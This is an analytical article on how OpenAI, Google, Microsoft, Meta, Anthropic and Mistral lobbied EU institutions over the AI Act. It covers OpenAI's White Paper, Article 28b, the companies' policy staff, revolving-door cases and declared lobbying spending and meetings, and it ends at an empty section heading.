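# AI companies' policy chiefs in Brussels and their lobbying on the EU AI Act

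## The AI Act and the first lobbying on general-purpose AI, April 2021 to June 2023

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Representatives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral lobbied the EU institutions over what it would require of companies that build AI models, both while the law was being written and while it was being put into practice. Much of the evidence of this lobbying comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both want to curb corporate influence on politics, so the documents they obtained deserve more weight than their conclusions.

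An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, where national governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates among countries every six months. Each amends the proposal separately. An MEP called the rapporteur leads Parliament's work on a bill, and the AI Act had two, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they settle the final text with the Commission in closed talks called the trilogue.

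The Commission sorted AI by its use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens' trustworthiness, and to leave most others, such as spam filters, nearly free of rules. The strictest rules short of a ban applied to "high-risk" systems, for example in hiring, education and policing. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, puts these at an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. The provider of a high-risk system would have to use good data, keep technical documentation and records, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity (Commission text, printed beside Parliament's amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database). Before selling the system, the provider would have to demonstrate all this in a "conformity assessment", which in most cases it would carry out itself.

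A large language model is hard to classify under such a scheme, because the same model can translate a menu or sift job applications, and only the second use is high-risk. The Commission at first left these general-purpose models out. It saw no need even to define them, because "only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. The Council added them to its draft in November 2021. In 2022 the French presidency proposed duties for their providers that were milder than the high-risk rules, and some governments objected to any duties at all.

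### Who should carry the duties

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered the French proposal by arguing that the duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, made this argument in April 2022 at a Politico conference that Google sponsored and where Benifei also appeared. In a July 2022 paper, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn, Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose" of a general tool.

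The US government gave the fullest reasoning in a paper to the same presidency, excerpted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). It argued that a supplier may have "limited visibility" of how and in what setting customers later use its system. The argument has some merit, because managing the risks of a hiring tool means asking which applicants it might treat unfairly and how, and a developer with thousands of customers cannot do that for each customer.

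But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias in it, whereas the developer can at least test for one. Schyns argued that few small companies would ever build their own models, so exempting the developers would leave a "massive hole" in the law and shift the work of compliance to small firms. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, reported that large technology companies had asked some small firms in its network to sign a letter against the general-purpose rules. The alliance advised them not to. Allied for Startups, a lobby group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign, and replied that the duties would also fall on many European start-ups.

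The claim of limited visibility is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told officials about its own business. It sold GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, through an online interface, which it said allowed it to review sign-ups, monitor customers' applications and stop repeated abuse.

MEPs were split the same way by their June 2022 deadline for amendments. The Greens and the Left wanted any system with undetermined uses to count as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developer to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party wanted to add a limited conformity assessment, and the conservative ECR group wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such.

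The Council adopted its position in December 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Some high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide which ones and in what form only after a consultation and an impact assessment. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more and called it a win for the large technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a follow-up report of November 2023, also links the outcome to their "intense push". The delay suited the companies, but it is harder to say whether they caused it. Governments negotiate in secret in the Council, their diplomats need not declare meetings with lobbyists, and some governments had opposed the French proposal from the start.

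### OpenAI's approach to the Commission

OpenAI's part in this lobbying was not public until June 2023, when the TIME journalist Perrigo (2023) reported the results of freedom-of-information requests to the Commission in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried "that more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that the employees had not explained "what good regulation should look like".

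OpenAI wrote a seven-page White Paper for Commission and Council officials in September 2022. It first addressed a clause in the French draft under which a provider could escape the general-purpose rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward providers for not studying misuse, since a provider that studied it carefully would have more such reasons and lose the exemption sooner. It proposed to exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, assessed possible misuse from time to time and took reasonable measures against it.

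The point about incentives is good, but the remedy is weaker, because OpenAI's proposed wording gave no outsider a say in whether an assessment was adequate. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, who read the White Paper for TIME, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

In a report of April 2022, Parliament's rapporteurs proposed adding to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, any system whose text "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with some audio and video. OpenAI feared that this would make GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E "inherently" high-risk, because both could produce convincing fakes. It suggested dropping the addition and relying on Article 52, which already covered telling people when they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content.

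The White Paper's remaining requests were narrower:

- **Safety updates.** The Act required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that a provider makes for safety, such as an update to catch new kinds of hate speech, so long as it did not expect them to harm anyone. If harm appeared later, the provider would undo the change and have it assessed. In a footnote OpenAI admitted that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might never face such assessments itself.
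- **Job adverts and exam questions.** OpenAI agreed that a system which makes hiring decisions, or serves as a main input to them, should be high-risk. It did not want the category to catch a customer who used GPT-3 to draft job descriptions, or a teacher who used it to draft test questions, when a person reviewed the result.
- **Changes to the list.** OpenAI wanted a quick way to add uses to Annex III and to take them off, and it welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission delete entries.

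### From the high-risk proposal to Article 28b

ChatGPT changed the debate in Parliament. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed to treat as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German MEP of the European People's Party, replied that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 declared lobby meetings on AI in Parliament that month. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments. According to meeting minutes, Microsoft also told the Commission that month to regulate "the risk of the applications and not […] the technology".

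On 31 March OpenAI showed Commission officials the safety features of ChatGPT. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's phrase for releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people use it. OpenAI also said it could instruct a model to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had shown ways around such refusals.

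Two weeks later, Parliament had drafted a different plan. The *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), dated 14 April, created a category of "foundational models", defined as systems trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A new Article 28b set out what their providers would have to do before release, whatever the eventual use. Providers would have to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and have the model evaluated, in both cases with independent experts. They would also have to vet their training data, document the model for firms building on it, and register it in an EU database. The draft also required "know your business customer" checks, which meant collecting each customer's identity documents and a promise of lawful use, sampling what customers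 did with the model, and reporting serious incidents.

By June the article was less demanding in places. It now mentioned independent experts only as an example of an "appropriate" method, and the customer checks were gone. But MEPs had added duties on energy use, and providers of generative models now had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The two drafts contain no reasons for these changes, so they do not show whether companies asked for them, though Microsoft later asked governments to delete the remaining mention of independent experts.

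Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring world capitals in these weeks and calling for AI regulation. In mid-May he urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful systems. Later that month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU's bill. He said the company would do its best to follow the law, but would pull out of the EU if that proved impossible. He soon withdrew the warning and said OpenAI had no plans to leave. A Corporate Europe Observatory report counts the episode as part of an effort by technology executives to water down Parliament's text. It may well have been, but the doubt about compliance had some basis, since the report also cites a Stanford University study in which most model providers fell short of the draft requirements, especially on copyright and energy.

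### The White Paper beside Parliament's text

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The amended text was Parliament's opening position for the trilogue, although Perrigo described it as the final text of the law. Comparing it with the White Paper can therefore show only how far OpenAI's lobbying had succeeded by then.

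| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default for general-purpose systems | Foundation models are not high-risk as such, but Article 28b applies to them | Yes, with new duties |
| Drop the high-risk entry on human-seeming content | Annex III has no such entry; Article 52 covers disclosure | Yes |
| Keep the drafting of job adverts off the high-risk list | "Advertising vacancies" becomes "placing targeted job advertisements" | Largely |
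| Keep the drafting of exam questions off the list | The entry on assessing students stays; a general filter may exempt harmless tools | Indirectly |
| No new assessment after safety updates | A recital exempts some security updates | In part |
| A way to take uses off the list | The Commission may remove them | Yes |

On high-risk status, Parliament came close to the division of responsibility that the companies had wanted. Under the amended Article 28 on EUR-Lex, a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must hand over documentation and give the new provider technical access or other help. MEPs also adopted the argument against the companies' position, justifying the duties on foundation models by the customer's "lack of control" over how a developer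 builds one.

The outcome for exam questions is less clear-cut. OpenAI had proposed new wording for the education entries, but MEPs kept the Commission's phrase about "assessing students" and added two more entries, one of them on software that watches for cheating. A tool that drafts exam questions could escape the high-risk category only through a change to Article 6, under which a listed use had to pose a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights to count as high-risk. The tool's maker could send the authorities a reasoned notice that it posed no such risk. The authorities would have three months to object, and a company that sold a wrongly classified system before then would face a fine. This is probably the exemption Leufer had in mind when he told Perrigo that a later change "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", and it does give OpenAI much of what it wanted.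 But MEPs also widened entries that OpenAI had tried to narrow. OpenAI's wording covered systems that make decisions on admissions or promotion, and MEPs included systems that "materially influence" those decisions.

Parliament's recital 66 called for a new assessment after an unplanned change that may create a new unacceptable risk and significantly affect compliance, or when the system's intended purpose changes. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but impose no duties. Recital 66 exempted updates "for security reasons", but only if they "do not amount to a substantial modification", which is circular. OpenAI's hate-speech update would probably have escaped a new assessment, since it was unlikely to create an unacceptable risk or change the system's purpose. But the recital did not include the plain exemption for safety work that OpenAI had asked for.

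### Did OpenAI get what it asked for?

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo after reading the White Paper. In the article, her remark comes directly after the discussion of the missing entry for human-seeming content, and she was right about that entry. But the remark is too strong if applied to everything the White Paper asked for, because the requests on exam questions and safety updates only partly succeeded.

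It is harder still to show that OpenAI's request was the reason. Google had publicly argued the central point five months before the White Paper, and Microsoft and the US government pressed it the same autumn. Three groups of MEPs had proposed similar amendments by June 2022. OpenAI sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, but the text that resembles it came from Parliament. The company met MEPs in 2023, but freedom-of-information requests do not cover MEPs' records as they do the Commission's, and little is known about what was said.

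OpenAI says it commented "at the request of policymakers". That is plausible, because an official complained after the June meeting that the company had not said what it wanted. An invitation would not make OpenAI's requests less self-interested, but it would make the White Paper look more like part of an ordinary consultation than the covert campaign TIME's headline suggests.

Article 28b goes against the companies' main argument by attaching duties to the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use. The White Paper does not request anything like it. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the separate category of foundation models, understandably, since the alternative was the rapporteurs' March proposal. Chander complained that the new rules were "much less broad" than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. OpenAI had fared well compared with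 that earlier work, but it faced considerably more regulation than under the Commission's 2021 draft, which placed no obligations on general-purpose models as such.

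## The companies' EU policy heads, the former officials among them, and their declared lobbying

When the trilogue on the AI Act began in mid-2023, Google, Meta and Microsoft already had long-established lobbying offices in Brussels. Google and Microsoft had for years held more meetings with MEPs on AI than any other companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI was only then building a European policy team. Mistral, a French developer of language models, had started in May with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as a founding adviser.

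Top executives did some of the lobbying themselves. Around the time of Altman's tour, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, to announce a voluntary "AI Pact" for the period before the law took effect. Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month later. The companies' policy staff handled the regular contact with officials and MEPs.

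### OpenAI

Sandro Gianella led OpenAI's policy work in Europe from mid-2023. The job also covered the Middle East and Central Asia, according to a speaker's biography from a Berlin conference (AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*). Gianella had earlier worked on technology regulation at Google, then built up the public policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the payments company Stripe. OpenAI's EU policy lead in Brussels was Olga Nowicka, who had worked at Microsoft and the software company Workday (ZEW's *Bio of Olga Nowicka*).

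OpenAI also lobbied in national capitals, which matters because of the governments' role in the Council. It joined Germany's lobby register in April 2024. The Bundestag's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025), its register entry, lists the AI Act as the only specific law it was lobbying on. OpenAI named four lobbyists, including Gianella, but put their combined work in 2024 at a fifth of one full-time job and the cost at €10,001 to €20,000.

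Tom Duff Gordon, a vice president at OpenAI, heads its policy work for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy*). He previously ran international policy at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for nearly four years (TokenPost's *Tom Duff Gordon Leaves Coinbase to Join OpenAI*). Before that he oversaw relations with EU and UK authorities at the bank Credit Suisse. A profile from his Coinbase years, The Block's *Tom Duff Gordon*, adds that he co-chaired the European policy committee of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, one of the biggest financial lobby groups in Brussels. His background is therefore in lobbying on financial rules, and he joined OpenAI after the AI Act had become law.

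OpenAI has also hired more senior people to deal with governments. The lawyer Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), a notice from her former law firm, Jenner & Block. In November Jill Hazelbaker, until then Uber's president, became chief corporate affairs officer. She reports to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and had turned the job down in the spring, according to Constantin's *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (2026).

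Companies sometimes have someone other than their regional policy head negotiate with the Commission. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, Britain's finance minister until 2016, to run "OpenAI for Countries", which works with governments on AI infrastructure (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025)). By May 2026 Osborne was also leading the company's talks with the Commission about access to a new model that could find weaknesses in computer systems, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

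### Anthropic and the hearing of July 2026

Anthropic advertised for an analyst on its international policy team to develop its policy positions and build relationships with the EU institutions, think tanks and academics (Anthropic's *External Affairs, Brussels*). Its policy lead in Germany is Wibke Reincke, who previously worked for Amazon Web Services and as a US State Department adviser on economic and technology policy at the embassy in Berlin (AIDAQ's *Wibke Reincke*).

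Parliament's internal market committee invited Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, to a hearing on 14 July 2026, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. In June, the US government had required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, though the government had lifted the restriction by the time of the hearing. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green MEP who had met OpenAI in 2023, asked how Anthropic would keep people in Europe safe and prevent anyone from using a model "for geopolitical gain".

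Greenberg answered the security part of the question in some detail. He described Project Glasswing, in which about 150 organisations use Anthropic's technology to look for flaws in their own systems, and said they had found more than 10,000 in the first month. He said only this about the American restrictions: Anthropic would work with the US government towards a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments abroad. Van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

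That is a lot to conclude from one absence. An engineer was a reasonable choice for questions about cybersecurity, and Greenberg also spoke of constructive conversations with the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. But MEPs mainly wanted to know whether European customers could rely on a company that the US government could order to cut them off, and Heck was better placed to answer that.

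Anthropic soon added two people above its national policy staff. On 4 August it named Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). At the start of September Matt Clifford became managing director for international affairs, responsible for government relations outside North America, including the EU. Clifford works in London and reports to Cuéllar, according to a news item that the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted with the comment "Ah the beautiful revolving door".

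### Former officials

Penfrat was referring to Clifford's time as AI adviser to two British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. Clifford also wrote the British government's AI action plan and has remained chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The Stack reported that a British MP called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in them.

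Any conflict of interest would concern British public money. Neither Clifford nor Osborne worked for the EU institutions, and Osborne left the British government five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They have standing and contacts among politicians, which can help a company in Brussels, but no inside knowledge of how officials drafted the law.

A Commission official who had worked on the Act would bring knowledge of it to a new employer. Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations is meant to limit the use of such knowledge. For two years after leaving, former officials must tell their institution about any job they intend to take. If the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. In principle, former senior officials also may not lobby their old colleagues for 12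 months about matters they were responsible for.

There is little evidence that the six companies have recruited Commission or Parliament officials who worked on the AI Act. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, lists hiring former politicians among corporate lobbyists' usual methods. But neither this study nor *Byte by byte* names an official who made such a move. Neither was designed to trace these moves, so there may still have been some.

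The best-documented move was in the opposite direction, from a company into the European Parliament. Aura Salla was Meta's head of EU affairs in Brussels, won a seat in the Finnish parliament in 2023, and later became an MEP for the European People's Party. The European Parliament then made her rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to ease EU digital laws. Her part covers data rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rather than the AI Act.

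*5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reports that seven watchdog organisations wrote to the industry committee in February 2026, saying Salla should have declared a possible conflict of interest when she took the role. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said a declaration would have forced the committee to vote on her appointment. Vranken conceded that she "might have passed that vote", but said the committee would at least have discussed her past openly. Salla replied that she had followed Parliament's rules and that all her meetings with companies were in the transparency register. She said she had sold her Meta shares when she entered the Finnish parliament and had had no ties to the company since.

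Her reply was about money, but the watchdogs had complained mostly about disclosure. A former lobbyist with no financial interest left in a company can still share much of its outlook, and colleagues might reasonably want to discuss that before giving her a file on which Meta was lobbying hard. But her past was no secret, and nobody has shown that Meta influenced her work as rapporteur.

Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario also report that Salla ranked 13th among MEPs for meetings with American companies, with 23 in 16 months. This adds little to the case against her, because the meetings were with 21 different firms, so few can have met her more than once, and any rapporteur on a major digital law would attract such requests.

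### Declared spending

Figures on what the companies spend come from the EU's Transparency Register, in which lobbying organisations declare their own staff, budgets and interests. More than 17,000 organisations have signed up, according to Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the entries and publish totals for the technology industry, which the press then reports. The totals do not all cover the same organisations:

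| Year | Declared annual spending | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €97 million | The technology sector |
| 2023 | €113 million | The technology sector |
| 2025 | €151 million | The technology sector |
| 2026 | €73 million | Only the 23 biggest spenders, each declaring at least €1 million |

The biggest spenders' declared budgets have risen by 57.8 per cent since 2020, and by more in absolute terms than those of any other industry, although the last two rows alone might suggest that spending had halved. The sector as a whole declared 890 lobbyists in 2025, up from an earlier 699. According to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, ten companies and associations accounted for €49 million of that year's €151 million in lobbying spending.

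Meta declares a lobbying budget of €10 million or more, the highest of any single company in any industry, up from about €4.25 million in 2020. Microsoft declares €7 million, up from €5 million. Google raised its declared budget by €1 million between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's German entry covers only lobbying of the German parliament and government, so it can't be used to estimate the company's spending in Brussels.

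None of these sums measures spending on the AI Act alone. Meta also lobbies on data protection, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and a planned law against addictive design. Microsoft has told the Commission that faster permits for data centres are a "strategic priority". Companies do not have to break down their lobbying budgets by subject, so a rise in Meta's spending after 2021 could reflect its lobbying on any of these subjects.

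The amounts are also imprecise because companies declare a range, such as €500,000 to €599,999. LobbyControl normally counts the lower end, so its totals are too low if companies declare honestly. Entries describe a past year, and companies update them at different times. The register is voluntary, and its staff cannot fine anyone for a false entry.

The two groups believe that many companies declare too little. They cite, for example, the airline KLM, which reports three full-time lobbyists and a Brussels office but spending of less than €200,000 a year. None of the examples discussed in the study is an AI company. When the groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. But the resulting corrections added only €2.45 million to declared spending and removed about €45 million by reducing or deleting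 entries.

Most of the errors by value were thus overstatements, so a total drawn from the raw register can be too high as well as too low. The groups' results also depend on which entries they believe. For the 2026 study, they left out 16 entries as implausibly high. These came from little-known organisations without a Brussels office or passes to Parliament, so they do not show that the large technology companies overstate their budgets.

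A company's own budget also leaves out much of the lobbying done on its behalf. Raphaël Kergueno told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that a company that is "smart in Brussels" also has its trade association and think tanks push its position. For example, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU supports Google and Microsoft and declares its own budget.

### Meetings

Meeting records give more detail about lobbying on AI, because officials and MEPs note the subject of each meeting. For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory searched descriptions of MEPs' meetings, collected on 12 October 2023, for "AI" and similar terms in several languages. It found 277 meetings that year, 225 of them before Parliament's vote in June. Companies and trade associations took part in 185, or two-thirds, up from 56 per cent in 2019 to 2022. Civil society groups took part in about a tenth. Google, Microsoft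 and the American Chamber of Commerce met MEPs most often. OpenAI had seven meetings, four of them in March.

The imbalance was greater in the Commission. Senior officials there held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their personal staff. These figures also stop in the autumn, before the negotiations ended, so industry's share for the full year may differ.

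Industry's large share of meetings on AI is partly to be expected, since companies have the most to lose from a law that regulates them and there are more of them in Brussels. But companies and trade associations make up a little under half of the organisations in the register today, and non-governmental organisations about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the figures are from different years, but it suggests that industry had more than its proportional share of these meetings and civil society considerably less.

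The counts can both understate and overstate lobbying. A search for "AI" misses a meeting that an MEP recorded only as "digital policy", while a short courtesy call counts as much as a detailed discussion of a draft article. The totals also do not show whether a lobbyist requested a meeting or an MEP arranged it to get technical advice.

Later figures are hard to compare with those of 2023. Around the start of 2025 the Commission began to publish the meetings of far more of its officials, so its lists would have grown even if lobbyists had held no more meetings than before. The change affects the two campaign groups' figure, reported by Kroet, of more than one meeting a day on average between large technology companies and Commission officials. That figure also covers meetings on every subject, whereas the 97 meetings of 2023 were about AI.

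A narrower count by the news service Table.Media, cited by LobbyControl, avoids part of this problem. It covers meetings with commissioners' cabinets, their personal teams of advisers. Companies had more of these meetings in 2025 than in any year since records began in 2014. Non-governmental organisations' share fell from 22 per cent under the previous Commission to 16 per cent under the current one.

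Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft held 458 meetings with 206 MEPs in the roughly 16 months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to data Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario took from the firm MEP Analytics. That is about three times as many as the US mission to the EU and the American Chamber of Commerce combined. The leading American technology firms averaged 44.5 meetings a month, up from 37.1 before Trump's return.

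This rise of 20 per cent is weak evidence for the article's claim that influence is growing under Trump. The earlier average covers only the months from July 2024, when a newly elected Parliament was on its summer break and then setting up its committees. Lobbying would probably have increased after that under any American president.

The European People's Party, the largest group, accounted for 35.6 per cent of American organisations' meetings with MEPs. Kergueno noted that the Socialists are also a large group but had much less contact with the big technology companies, and attributed the difference partly to the People's Party's support for deregulation. Vranken found that in December 2025 and January 2026 Meta met the far-right Patriots for Europe more often than any other group. He suspects that Meta expects the People's Party to need far-right votes to pass some deregulation.

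## Mistral, Cédric O and the final negotiations, June 2023 to March 2024

Parliament needed the Council's agreement in the trilogue, so a company that wanted lighter duties on foundation models could now seek them through a few large governments. Mistral was well placed to do this, although it had only about twenty employees. The French government hoped the company would build a European rival to ChatGPT, and Mistral's founding adviser, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022.

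As a minister, O had wanted the EU to go further than the United States. "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," he told a technology conference in New York in 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of O's sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence.

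Soon after Parliament's vote, O started an open letter against its text with the Airbus chairman René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. About 150 European companies signed it, warning that developers of foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and that Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. O also wrote that the bill "de facto prohibits the emergence of European [Large Language Models]", as Corporate Europe Observatory reported.

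The argument about costs has some merit, since a firm of twenty people must assign a much larger share of its staff to paperwork than Google does. But Parliament's Article 28b did not ban anyone from developing a model, and the large American developers also fell short of its requirements. High fixed costs are a reason to ask less of small developers, but not to exempt Google's models too.

O told the inquiry in May 2026 that his positions had not changed "one iota". He said he had always supported rules on risky uses of AI and objected only to rules on the technology itself. He compared AI to a hammer, saying that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where the blow lands. O's distinction does make his 2022 remark compatible with his later campaign. He also regretted the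 EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules, although those rules would burden his new company, which sells AI products for children's education.

His chronology is less convincing. He said the provisions he objected to had entered the bill in September 2023, but the open letter attacked the text Parliament had adopted in June. The French presidency of the Council had proposed duties for general-purpose systems in 2022, around the time he left office.

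### What O was free to do

The HATVP, the French authority that rules on which private jobs former ministers may take, let O start his consultancy in 2022. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) set these main conditions:

- **Companies he had dealt with.** O could not work for, advise or invest in a company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, contracted with it or proposed decisions about it.
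- **Ministries.** He could not lobby or otherwise approach the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025.
- **Former colleagues.** He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former ministerial advisers who still held public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The HATVP's ruling only "suggests" that O consult the authority before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the HATVP had forbidden him to "own shares in tech companies", but the ruling contains no such general ban. O could not have taken decisions about Mistral as a minister, because the company did not exist then. According to *Portes tournantes*, a report on the revolving door by the French campaign group Observatoire des multinationales, the HATVP refused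 to let him join the IT company Atos because the administration he was in charge of had supported it.

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that O's Mistral shares had "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". That figure was probably the value of his stake on paper rather than money he had received. Founders normally pay very little for their shares, so nearly all of that sum would be profit if he sold.

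The ban on lobbying was a bigger problem for O than the rules on shares, because his job at Mistral was public affairs and he could not approach the economy and digital ministries, which worked on France's position on the AI Act. But the ban did not mention the EU institutions or the president, who is not a member of the Government under the French constitution. It also did not stop O from writing articles and open letters. Corporate Europe Observatory credits him with an "outsized role" in shaping the French position, but cites no meeting between him and a ministry covered by the ban.

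O sat on a committee on generative AI set up by Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta. The seat let him advise the government on AI without having to approach anyone. It is unclear whether accepting such an invitation would break a ban on "any approach, including lobbying".

On 20 December 2023, Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, asked how Cédric O, a former minister working for a company with its own interests, could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy. According to the Sénat's official record (2023), she also accused him of trying to weaken the EU law as "the best advocate of the American giants", and said he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that preventing such conflicts was the HATVP's job. He denied that private interests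 had dictated France's position and said the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest.

Barrot did not say whether O had declared Mistral. Whether O had to depends on how his role is described. The 2022 ruling covered his consultancy, so if Mistral was just a client, the authority had only suggested that he seek its advice. If co-founding a company counted as a new professional activity, he had to apply again.

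He did apply for other positions. As the talks in Brussels were reaching a crisis, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) let him join the strategic council of a private technical college and repeated the lobbying ban. In June 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Three months later, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his education company, again with a lobbying ban until May 2025. The ruling does not mention Mistral, so it does not settle the senator's complaint.

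### What Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments

The American companies were also writing to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their papers through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. Meta sent a 134-page table modelled on the one the negotiators used, with the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's texts in the first three columns. The negotiators used the fourth column for the draft agreement. Meta used it for "Meta's suggestion", rewording dozens of articles and giving its reasons.

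Google wrote in early September that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would classify too many general-purpose systems as high-risk. But it wanted to exempt models that a company did not put on the market.

Google, Meta and Microsoft also opposed the duty to summarise copyrighted training material, which Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact, and Microsoft wanted to report only on energy efficiency. Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people about AI to cover only "image, audio and video", and Google wanted it to cover only "deep fakes". Either change would have exempted chatbots that produce only text.

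In October the negotiators considered dividing foundation models into tiers. The top tier would cover "very capable" models that went beyond the state of the art, and their providers would face regular checks by outside auditors. The press reported the plan on 17 October. Four days earlier, Microsoft had sent governments an "updated position" asking them to focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated".

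Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is likely, because the new wording closely fits the unpublished plan, but not certain, because Google had already suggested in September that the law should focus on the most capable models. If there was a leak, it gave Microsoft several days to comment on a plan that most campaigners did not know about. Google responded a few days later and opposed the top tier, comparing the plan to inspecting how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it.

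### Paris, Berlin and the November breakdown

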